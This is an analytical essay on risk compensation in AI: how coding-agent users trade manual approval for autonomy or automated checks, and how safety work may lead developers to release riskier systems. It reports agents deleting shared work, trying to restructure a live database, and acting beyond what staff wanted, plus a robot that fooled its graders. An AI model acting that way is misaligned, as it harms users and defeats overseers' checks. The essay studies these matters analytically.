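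When users approve an action, they let the agent run a command before anyone has seen the result. The command can delete data or send a file elsewhere, and reviewing the finished code may not reveal the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases in which the company's own agent deleted shared work after misreading an instruction and tried to restructure a live database.

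Users who tire of a coding agent's permission requests can tell it to stop asking about certain commands, or to stop asking altogether. They therefore choose how much to delegate and how much to check, and the companies that make these agents have records of those choices.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, some from its coding agent, Claude Code, and others from agents that customers had built. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

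People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious tasks.

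Anthropic's staff seemed to get better results with less supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

### Less checking or better supervision?

The rise in automatic approval looks like risk compensation, with people checking the agent less as they trust it more. Anthropic offers a more favourable interpretation, that experienced users may have replaced one kind of checking with another. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one, while those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

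The interruptions are only weak evidence that users were watching carefully. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Some people stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also gave the increase less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

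Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. But expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, so this shows only that the increase per turn could be misleading.

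A survey gives more direct evidence against the favourable interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. They found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by reviewing risky actions more closely or using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy for an activity also approved a type of action without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was significant.

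The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether the people who watched the agent's output closely were the ones who skimmed its permission requests. Anthropic suggests that users substitute watching the output for reading the requests, and Wu and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for later research.

### How much was manual approval worth?

Giving up manual approval reduces safety very little if people weren't reading the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did push back when they had something substantial to judge.

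Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The agent was no more reliable late in a session than early on, so this decline can't be a response to better AI. Boredom could explain it, or trust built up over a series of harmless requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are at work.

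An automated check missed 11% of the same commands, while the testers missed 86.4%. If those rates held in ordinary use, a developer who switched to the check could let the agent attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands without more of them getting through. People can therefore spend less effort on checking while overall checking improves. However, real mistakes may be harder to spot than test cases. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted.

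Many users had already found riskier ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which in practice allows almost anything.

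Both companies now offer automated checks in place of most human approvals. Trębacz and colleagues say Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated check, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic made its check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Since then, a rise in automatic approval has been a poor measure of users' trust, because many may have just kept the default.

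### Experience, better models or different users

As users granted agents more autonomy, they also gained experience, the models improved and new users joined. Granting more autonomy would be risk compensation for greater reliability only if people were responding to better models. If they do it because they have learned how reliable the agent already was, they are correcting an earlier misjudgement, although they still take on extra risk.

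The comparison of new and experienced users is mostly about experience, but it also mixes different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show how much each one changed. Even then, some of the change would come from users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

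Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns got longer, because the increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. But users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth increase.

Outside data suggest that people respond to new models, at least for a while. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, tracked Claude Code sessions from mid-March to late April 2026 at companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. With Claude Opus 4.6, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes. With the newer Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes as people began using the model, and then settled near 90, so the new model brought no clear lasting increase.

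A turn can also be long without the work being ambitious. One agent that jellyfishresearch examined ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

New users can change the averages even if existing users keep the same habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic thinks the new users may be part of the reason, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

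The staff figures avoid some of these problems because they come from one company, but the models, the tasks and the employees' experience could all have changed between August and December. Users might also have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, rather than because they trusted it more.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to limit, see or undo the agent's actions. Better models alone might therefore increase delegation less than the first figure suggests, and an undo button might increase it without any improvement in the model.

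### Does autonomy lag behind capability?

Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, even the longest turns rarely lasted more than about 42 minutes.

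Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the other is the time the agent ran. An agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. METR also tested models without human interaction or real consequences.

A bigger problem for the argument is that METR's estimate is for tasks the model completes half the time. If a completed task is worth $500 and a failed one costs $1,000 to put right, delegating without supervision pays only when the agent succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A user who closely supervises a task with a 50% success rate is therefore being sensible. Users may still grant agents less autonomy than would serve those users best, but METR's figure can't show that they do.

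If users take time to adjust after a model improves, the offset will seem small at first. Later, they may grant more autonomy while the model stays the same, and risk will rise with no new safety gain to balance it. A study would have to follow users long enough to include both periods.

### What agents are allowed to touch

Longer runs matter less if the agent can do little damage. In the February study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

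Small risks per action can add up over a session. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one irreversible action. The true share could be quite different, because the 0.8% figure comes from many kinds of agents, and irreversible actions probably cluster in certain sessions.

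Humans were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. But more complex tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and approving every step is less practical when a task has many. These figures also cover a single period, so they cannot be used to tell whether the stakes were rising.

Other data do cover changes over time. Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions estimated what a freelancer would charge for each task. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software. Some only let an agent read or analyse information, while others let it act, for example by editing files or sending money.

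| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the average Claude Code session (start = 100) | 100 | 127 | October 2025 – April 2026 |
| Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software | 14% | 21% | October 2025 – April 2026 |
| Share of tool downloads that let agents act | 27% | 65% | November 2024 – February 2026 |
| Public servers offering payment tools | 47 | 1,578 | January 2025 – February 2026 |

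The shift towards running software probably makes mistakes more harmful, because a mistake in a live system can reach customers before anyone reviews it. The increase in value is harder to interpret, because a freelancer's fee measures what the work is worth rather than the harm an error could do. A mistake in a cheap database change can do far more damage than one in an expensive report.

The number of servers offering payment tools rose 34-fold, but the total number of public agent tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payments did not clearly become a larger part of what agents could do. Stein found that most tools that let agents act supported medium-stakes work, although finance had unusually many high-stakes ones. Downloads show only that someone installed a tool, not what they let an agent do with it.

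People are delegating larger tasks, according to OpenAI's data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) put the share at 25.6% in a sample of users. Heavier use could explain part of the rise, because people who make more requests are more likely to make at least one very large one.

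More than 10% of users also ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week. Each agent then gets less attention, even if the user spends as much time supervising as before.

Developers don't seem to match the autonomy they grant agents closely to the stakes. Wu and colleagues found that developers granted somewhat less autonomy for security work than for testing, but differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation, while differences between developers explained 28%. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. This is worrying, though the survey can't show whether those actions were dangerous.

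### The missing losses

None of these studies estimates the offset, because none measures errors and the resulting losses both before and after the agent became more reliable. The doubling of the success rate among Anthropic's staff does not give the change in the error rate, which depends on the starting rate. If success rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, but if it rose from 45% to 90%, they fell by 82%. Many failures also waste only time, while a task that succeeds can still leak a password.

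The June study comes closer because it found that success rates and the value of the work both rose over the same seven months. If the loss from a failure grew in proportion to the task's estimated value, the 27% increase in value would cancel the gain from fewer failures only if failures had fallen by 21% or less. If failures had halved, the increase would offset 27% of the gain. Anthropic does not observe whether people used the code or what happened when they did, so the real losses could have changed by much more or much less.

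Anthropic has some data on harm, but they compare ways of supervising the agent rather than better and worse models. In May and June 2026, the company graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose how to supervise the agent, and the figures leave out sessions that were not flagged. If sessions with the automated check were three times as likely to be flagged as those with manual approval, they would have had a slightly higher rate of such harm overall.

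A developer could measure the offset by randomly dividing users into three groups when it releases a more reliable model. The first group would keep the old model, the second would get the new one with their permissions and tasks fixed, and the third would get the new one and be free to change both. If losses per user were $100, $50 and $70, the new model would save $50 with permissions and tasks fixed but only $30 when users could change them, an offset of 40%. The second group might still pay less attention to the new model, which would make the experiment underestimate the offset. Serious losses are also rare, so the experiment would need a very large number of users, which the biggest developers have.

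## AI developers: whether safety work brings riskier releases

AI companies also choose how much risk to take when they decide how capable a system to build and how widely to release it. Safety research could lead them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model more reliable, so it may also make a company comfortable releasing a more capable one. The economist Philip Trammell gave this example in 2024, when he published a simple model of how safety work could make a catastrophe more likely.

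### A developer who can trade safety for capability

In Trammell's model, a new AI system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable the system is, how widely people use it, or both. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is:

chance of survival = e^(−*C* ÷ *S*)

If the system is safe, the developer's payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of doing without the system. A catastrophe is worth 0, so:

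expected payoff = e^(−*C* ÷ *S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from success at the proportional rate 1 ÷ (*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1 ÷ *S*. The developer does best by raising *C* until the two rates are equal, which gives:

*C* = *S* − *k*

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − *k* ÷ *S*))

These formulas apply when *S* exceeds *k*. Below that point, even a slightly capable system is not worth the risk, so the developer releases nothing and survival is certain. The table shows the results when *k* is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

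| Safety work (*S*) | *C*, no limit | Survival, no limit | *C*, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the developer also doubles *C* + *k* from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* triples from 1 to 3, so capability grows faster than safety. The risk of catastrophe rises from 39% to 53%, whereas it would have fallen to 22% if the developer had kept *C* at 1. The offset is 178%.

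Trammell attributes this to safety work reducing the risk that comes with each unit of capability, so that doubling *S* lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk. If *k* is 0, *C* always equals *S* and the chance of survival stays at 0.37, so the added capability fully offsets the safety work. If *k* is positive, the developer has something to lose and starts out cautious, which leaves more room to add capability in response. If *k* is negative, the developer would rather have the catastrophe than go without the system, and safety work raises the chance of survival.

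The limit on *C* produces the U shape in the last column. Once the developer has reached the highest useful level of capability, more safety work can only reduce the risk. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Safety improvements made flying popular, which brought more crashes, but later improvements made each flight much safer. Airlines gain little from flying recklessly, so they had little reason to offset those later improvements by taking more risks.

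### When safety work makes only modest systems safer

The exponential formula exaggerates the danger compared with some alternatives. If the chance of survival is 1 − *C*² ÷ *S* and *k* is 1, safety work still backfires, but survival only falls from 0.89 when *S* is 1 to 0.75 when *S* is 16, and it never drops below 0.67.

Both formulas assume that safety work helps at every level of capability, including levels previously too risky to release. If *S* instead rises from 2 to 4 only for systems with *C* up to 1, and stays at 2 for anything more capable, the developer has no reason to go beyond 1, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Trammell therefore suggests that, other things being equal, people should prefer safety work on the systems developers were going to release anyway. He adds that the most capable systems may receive less safety work from everyone else, which is a reason to work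 on those instead.

The developer in this model does no safety work of its own. A real developer might do less safety work when outsiders do more, an effect economists call crowding out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI. When the AI's provider invests more in safety, the companies that use it invest less, but total investment does not fall.

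### The same choice in an ordinary organisation

The mathematics isn't specific to AI developers. If each payment that a company's AI system approves has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing an error that ruins the company, the chance of surviving *n* payments is about e^(−*n* ÷ 2,000,000). This is Trammell's formula, where *C* is the number of payments the company hands over to the AI and *S* is the average number of payments per ruinous error.

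Suppose also that, without AI, the company is worth as much as the extra profit from 1 million automated payments, so *k* is 1 million. The company would automate 1 million payments and accept a 39% chance of ruin. If the system became twice as reliable, the company would automate 3 million payments and accept a 53% chance of ruin.

Few managers would take such a gamble. The model assumes that the company can always find more payments to automate, that each is as profitable as the last, and that its managers care only about the average outcome. If the company had only 1 million payments that it could automate, it would already have automated them all, and the more reliable system would cut the chance of ruin to 22%. Most errors also cost money without destroying the company, so it can learn from them and entrust less to the system.

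### Are developers holding back?

In the main reply to Trammell, a commenter pointed out that compensation needs "meaningful restraint". Safety work can lead developers to build and release more capable systems only if safety concerns are now holding them back. If they are already building and releasing the most capable systems they can, they are at the limit in the table, and safety work does only good. The commenter did not see much restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be any.

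Trammell largely agreed. He had not argued that compensation was large for AI, and he thought developers were then close to their limit because existing systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he thought this could change if a system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of catastrophe. Developers would then have strong reasons to hold back at first and to go ahead once the system seemed safer.

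This exchange implies that safety work is most likely to backfire with cautious developers, since those who don't care about safety are already going as fast as they can.

The commenter also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. Without agreement, the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk may be the one to press ahead. Such research can make developers more cautious even if it makes no system safer. Trammell accepted the point and recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities, partly because the results could correct developers who underestimate the risk.

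### When developers misjudge the improvement

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows exactly how much safer the system has become. Suppose *S* rises from 2 to 2.5 but the developer believes it has risen to 4. The developer raises *C* to 3 and expects a 0.47 chance of survival, but the true chance is 0.30. If *S* rises to 4 but the developer believes it has risen only to 2.5, the developer raises *C* to 1.5, and the chance of survival improves from 0.61 to 0.69. A safety improvement can thus reduce risk if developers underestimate it, even when it would increase risk if they judged it correctly. It is hard to reduce risk this way on purpose, because developers have to know about a safety technique to use it.

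*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways that work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could create a false sense of security. A system can appear aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people grading it. A technique can also work well on current systems and fail on more capable ones, so success now could persuade people that future systems need fewer precautions. And some companies may do safety work mainly to look responsible.

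Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, who have less reason than the developer to find that a system is safe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors. Better information could prevent the worse case, in which a developer takes more risk after a safety improvement that is mostly imaginary, but it would not stop a well-informed developer from taking more risk after a real improvement.

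### Delays before developers respond

A developer may need months or years to build a more capable system after a safety advance. Until then, people get the whole benefit. In the example where *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the risk first falls from 39% to 22% and rises to 53% only after the developer adjusts. As with users of coding agents, an early measurement would miss the compensation.

The delay is also valuable because it gives other people time to prepare, and because a further safety advance may arrive before the developer has responded to the first. Trammell therefore favours safety work in areas where developers would take a long time to respond. But the delay makes the offset hard to measure, because computing power, competition and many other things have also changed by the time a more capable system appears.

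### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, every increase in *S* raises the developer's expected payoff, even if it also raises the chance of catastrophe, because the developer gains more from the added capability than it loses from the added risk. This becomes a problem when other people have more to lose from a catastrophe than the developer does.

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very bad and very good alignment. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, releasing it is good for nearly everyone. In between, it can be safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but too dangerous for society. Alignment work that moves a system into that range, and no further, does harm. They note that this is an example of risk compensation, but still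 expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if people take precautions.

They describe the valley only in words, but Trammell's model can quantify it. Suppose society gets the same benefit from capability as the developer but values life without the system at 10 instead of 1. Capability again cannot exceed 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
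|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 11.8 |

The developer releases a system as soon as *S* exceeds 1, but the release benefits society only when *S* exceeds about 11.4. The valley is the range between these two values. Safety work that raises *S* from 1 to 4 makes society much worse off, while work that raises it from 4 to 30 makes society much better off. Someone deciding whether to fund safety work would need to know where in the valley developers are, which nobody can currently measure.

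Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a release when the risk is more than society would accept. In the example, a regulator with accurate information would block release until *S* reached 11.4. They also suggest that developers agree in advance to redistribute profits above some very high threshold. If a developer had to give away half of its gains from capability, it would behave as though *k* were 2. When *S* was 4, it would choose *C* = 2 instead of 3, which raises survival from 0.47 to 0.61. A rule that applied only to very high profits would have less effect on smaller gains.

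Another commenter on Trammell's model thought that developers and safety researchers mainly disagree about the size of the risk, and doubted that they want very different things. If that is right, a licensing dispute would be more about evidence than values. Trammell thought that values also differ, for example in how much people care about the distant future.

### Developers who compete

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for performance, as it does in motor racing. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled developers who can accept more risk in exchange for better performance, and the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets people try the model with different assumptions. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a breakthrough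 that makes every system safer at a given level of performance. Each company can then choose a riskier system with higher performance, and each expects its rivals to build one, so competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

The model also has a "performance boundary", beyond which better performance costs too much to be practical. Companies at the boundary cannot respond to a safety breakthrough by increasing performance, so the breakthrough always reduces risk. Trammell's limit on *C* has the same result. However, Modeling Cooperation warns that safety research might help companies push the boundary outwards, in which case even companies at the boundary would compensate to some extent.

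Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how worried to be. Modeling Cooperation considers an offset of more than 100% highly unlikely in practice, because in its model this requires a particular rule for deciding who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell thinks it should be the typical result when developers value life without the system and are holding back a lot. But he also assumes safety improvements that help at high levels of capability, and he expects the offset to be partial in most real cases. The main question is therefore whether a given technique would also protect much more capable systems. Safety researchers could investigate this for each technique.

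*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. Three companies divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. A company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all three. Gan starts with that risk at 75%, a figure from another group's scenario, and then makes safety research more productive.

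| Safety knowledge gained per month | Risk if companies kept the same pace | Computing power they then put into capabilities | Risk after they speed up | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 25% more | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% more | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 100% more | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies offset about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. The offset is smaller in the last row than in the row above because the companies have reached the model's limit on capabilities spending. These percentages illustrate the mechanism but can't be used as forecasts, because Gan chose many of the inputs, including the 50% that the companies spend at the start.

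When companies compete, safety work can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face no risk while their capabilities stay below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Above the threshold, they face a danger that stays the same or grows as they move further past it. In this model, safety research that raises the threshold faster makes the companies more likely to be able to sustain a pace that keeps them level with it. But a measure that only reduces the danger above the threshold makes them more likely to race past it.

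In the same model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concludes that when the danger is low relative to profits, each company keeps going whatever its rival does, and when the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that.

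Other policies can have mixed effects for similar reasons. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether more computing improves safety or performance faster. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of a related model, concludes that public knowledge of companies' capabilities seems to help in the early stages of a race. It also cautions against trusting any single model too much, including its own.

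There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development and could see what their opponent had done. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which supports the idea that rivalry increases risk-taking. The experiment did not test risk compensation. That would require making development safer for some participants and comparing their choices with those of the others.

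### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could hack into computer systems. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Hiner, in *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*, called the decision to hold back a top model a rare sign that caution could still beat competitive pressure. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

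The April decision counters part of the reply to Trammell. By then, at least one leading developer was holding back a finished model because of the danger, so compensation had become possible. The June release then followed the order that Trammell's model predicts, with the developer first adding safeguards and then expanding access.

Whether this increased the risk depends on how well the safeguards worked and how many more people tried to misuse the model. If general release led to 100 times as many dangerous requests, the number getting through would stay the same if safeguards stopped 99% of them, but would be five times as high if they stopped 95%. In July, outside testers failed to break Fable 5's safeguards but broke those of two rival models for less than $300 each. That is encouraging, but a test with a limited budget can't establish that safeguards stop as many as 99% of dangerous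 requests.

The safeguards also differed from an ordinary safety gain because they restricted what users could do. Better brakes help a driver even at reckless speeds. A safeguard that passes hacking requests to a weaker model leaves most users with the full model and gives would-be attackers a worse one. In Trammell's terms, it raises *C* for ordinary work while keeping it low where the danger is greatest. If it works, wider access need not add much to the risk that made Anthropic hold the model back.

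The two months between the releases make the case harder to interpret. Organisations with early access had time to fix some of their software, so the same hacking ability may have become less dangerous. Rivals were improving their models, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to release its own whether or not it had become safer. Anthropic may also have planned a general release all along, with the safeguards as the last step. In that case, adding the same safeguards without the wider release was never a real alternative, and the offset has no clear meaning.

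Restricting a release is also only partial restraint, because a company can keep training more capable models in the meantime. The effect on rivals is similar to that of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to set such limits. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, but developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

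Such a rule makes risk compensation official policy, because developers would respond to better safety by raising capability. OpenAI has said elsewhere that safety "is what allows progress to go further". The rule can still be a remedy, though, because it can stop developers from raising capability faster than safety.

Suppose a regulator in Trammell's model requires a survival chance of at least 95%. The developer can then set *C* no higher than about 5% of *S*. When *S* is 4, this limits *C* to about 0.2. Without the rule, the developer would choose 3 and the risk would be 53%. If *S* doubles under the rule, the developer doubles *C* and the risk stays at 5%, so the offset is 100%. A full offset is acceptable here because the remaining risk is low and the regulator chose it deliberately. With a fixed limit on *C*, every safety advance would reduce the risk further, but the developer would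 give up benefits that had become safe to pursue.

The 95% threshold matters more than the existence of a requirement. If "adequate" safeguards means good enough for the developer, the developer will choose *C* = *S* − *k*, as it would without the rule. Even with the 95% requirement, crossing ten limits with an independent 5% risk at each would carry a total risk of about 40%. A rule would therefore have to limit the total risk or require better safeguards at each step.

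Developers also need a measure of capability that they can't easily get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one based mainly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that this one omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies limited by the measure could put more effort into that stage, much as Formula One teams got around rules meant to slow their cars.

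A limit also lowers the risk much less if only one company accepts it. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan expects such audits to lower the risk, although companies would undo part of the gain by speeding up. The accord is also voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

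One test of whether a condition is a remedy is whether it ever stops a release the developer would otherwise have made. Anthropic's restriction in April seems to have done so for about two months. OpenAI's proposed limits have not yet been tested in this way. The test would be most informative when a company has a finished model, a rival close behind and safeguards that fall just short of what the condition requires.

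## When a safety gain is offset, and whether organisations using AI fit the pattern

People compensate for some safety measures much more than for others. A lecture by Hedlund, published in 2000 and summarised by Vrolix, sets out four conditions that affect whether they do. People have to notice the measure, and it has to affect them by changing the task or how safe they feel. They also need a motive to behave differently and the freedom to do so.

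Hedlund turned each condition into a rule of thumb about when people will not compensate. For example, drivers will not compensate if traffic rules tightly control how they drive. The rules of thumb are therefore better for predicting when people won't compensate than when they will. A driver who notices better brakes and is free to go faster may still prefer to keep the added safety.

In a later list, which Vrolix also describes, Elvik predicts more specifically that people will compensate more for large improvements than for small ones, and more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make accidents less harmful. Lund and O'Neil had suggested in 1986 that the second difference arises because drivers get direct feedback from a change such as better brakes but usually none from added protection in a crash. Elvik also expects more compensation where people have already adapted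 to a danger. For example, drivers who slow down because a road is narrow will probably speed up when it is widened.

### How the cases compare

The table applies Hedlund's conditions to seven cases and also shows who bears the harm and how soon mistakes are discovered. Most entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Case | Do people notice and feel it? | What extra risk brings | Freedom to take it | Who bears the harm | How soon mistakes show | Signs of compensation |
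|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Yes | A little time | High | People inside and outside the car | Crashes are rare | Weak |
| Antilock brakes | Some drivers do | A little time | High | People inside and outside the car | Crashes are rare | Mixed |
| Stability control | Seldom | A little time | High | People inside and outside the car | Crashes are rare | No full offset |
| Racing restraints | Yes | Prizes | Limited by race rules | Drivers, pit crews, spectators | During the race | Modest |
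| Partial automation | Constantly | Speed, and time for other things | High between warnings | People inside and outside the car | Crashes are rare | Clear, but offset unknown |
| Coding agents | Yes | More work, fewer interruptions | Users set permissions | Users, employers, customers | Seconds to months | More autonomy, but offset unknown |
| AI that approves payments | Yes, if errors become rarer | Lower staff costs | Managers set limits | The company and its customers | Days to months, or never | Not yet measured |

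The conditions fit the road cases only loosely. Stability control may have worked better than antilock brakes because drivers seldom notice it, or because they can't misuse it. In Formula One, Potter found the strongest response to changes that made accidents less deadly, the opposite of what Elvik predicted. With so many conditions and so few cases, almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The table is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting whether a safety gain will be offset.

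The clearest difference between the road and AI cases is the reward for taking more risk. Driving at 67 mph instead of 65 saves about 33 seconds on a 20-mile trip, while a company that lets an AI system approve payments saves a clerk's time on every payment. Why Social Science's *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* similarly says of workplace injuries that compensation is most likely when a risk brings a benefit, such as finishing a job faster.

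A large reward does not guarantee a large offset. Racing drivers compete for prizes, yet the NASCAR studies found only a modest response. The offset could be larger where a company's customers bear the losses from its errors. Economists call this moral hazard, which Vrolix says arises when one side of a deal can gain by making the other bear its costs, usually because the other lacks information. For example, customers can rarely tell how carefully a company checked a payment.

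### Do companies meet the conditions?

Most companies that use AI will notice when it improves. Developers advertise their new models, and a manager who ignores the advertising will still see fewer errors in the monthly figures.

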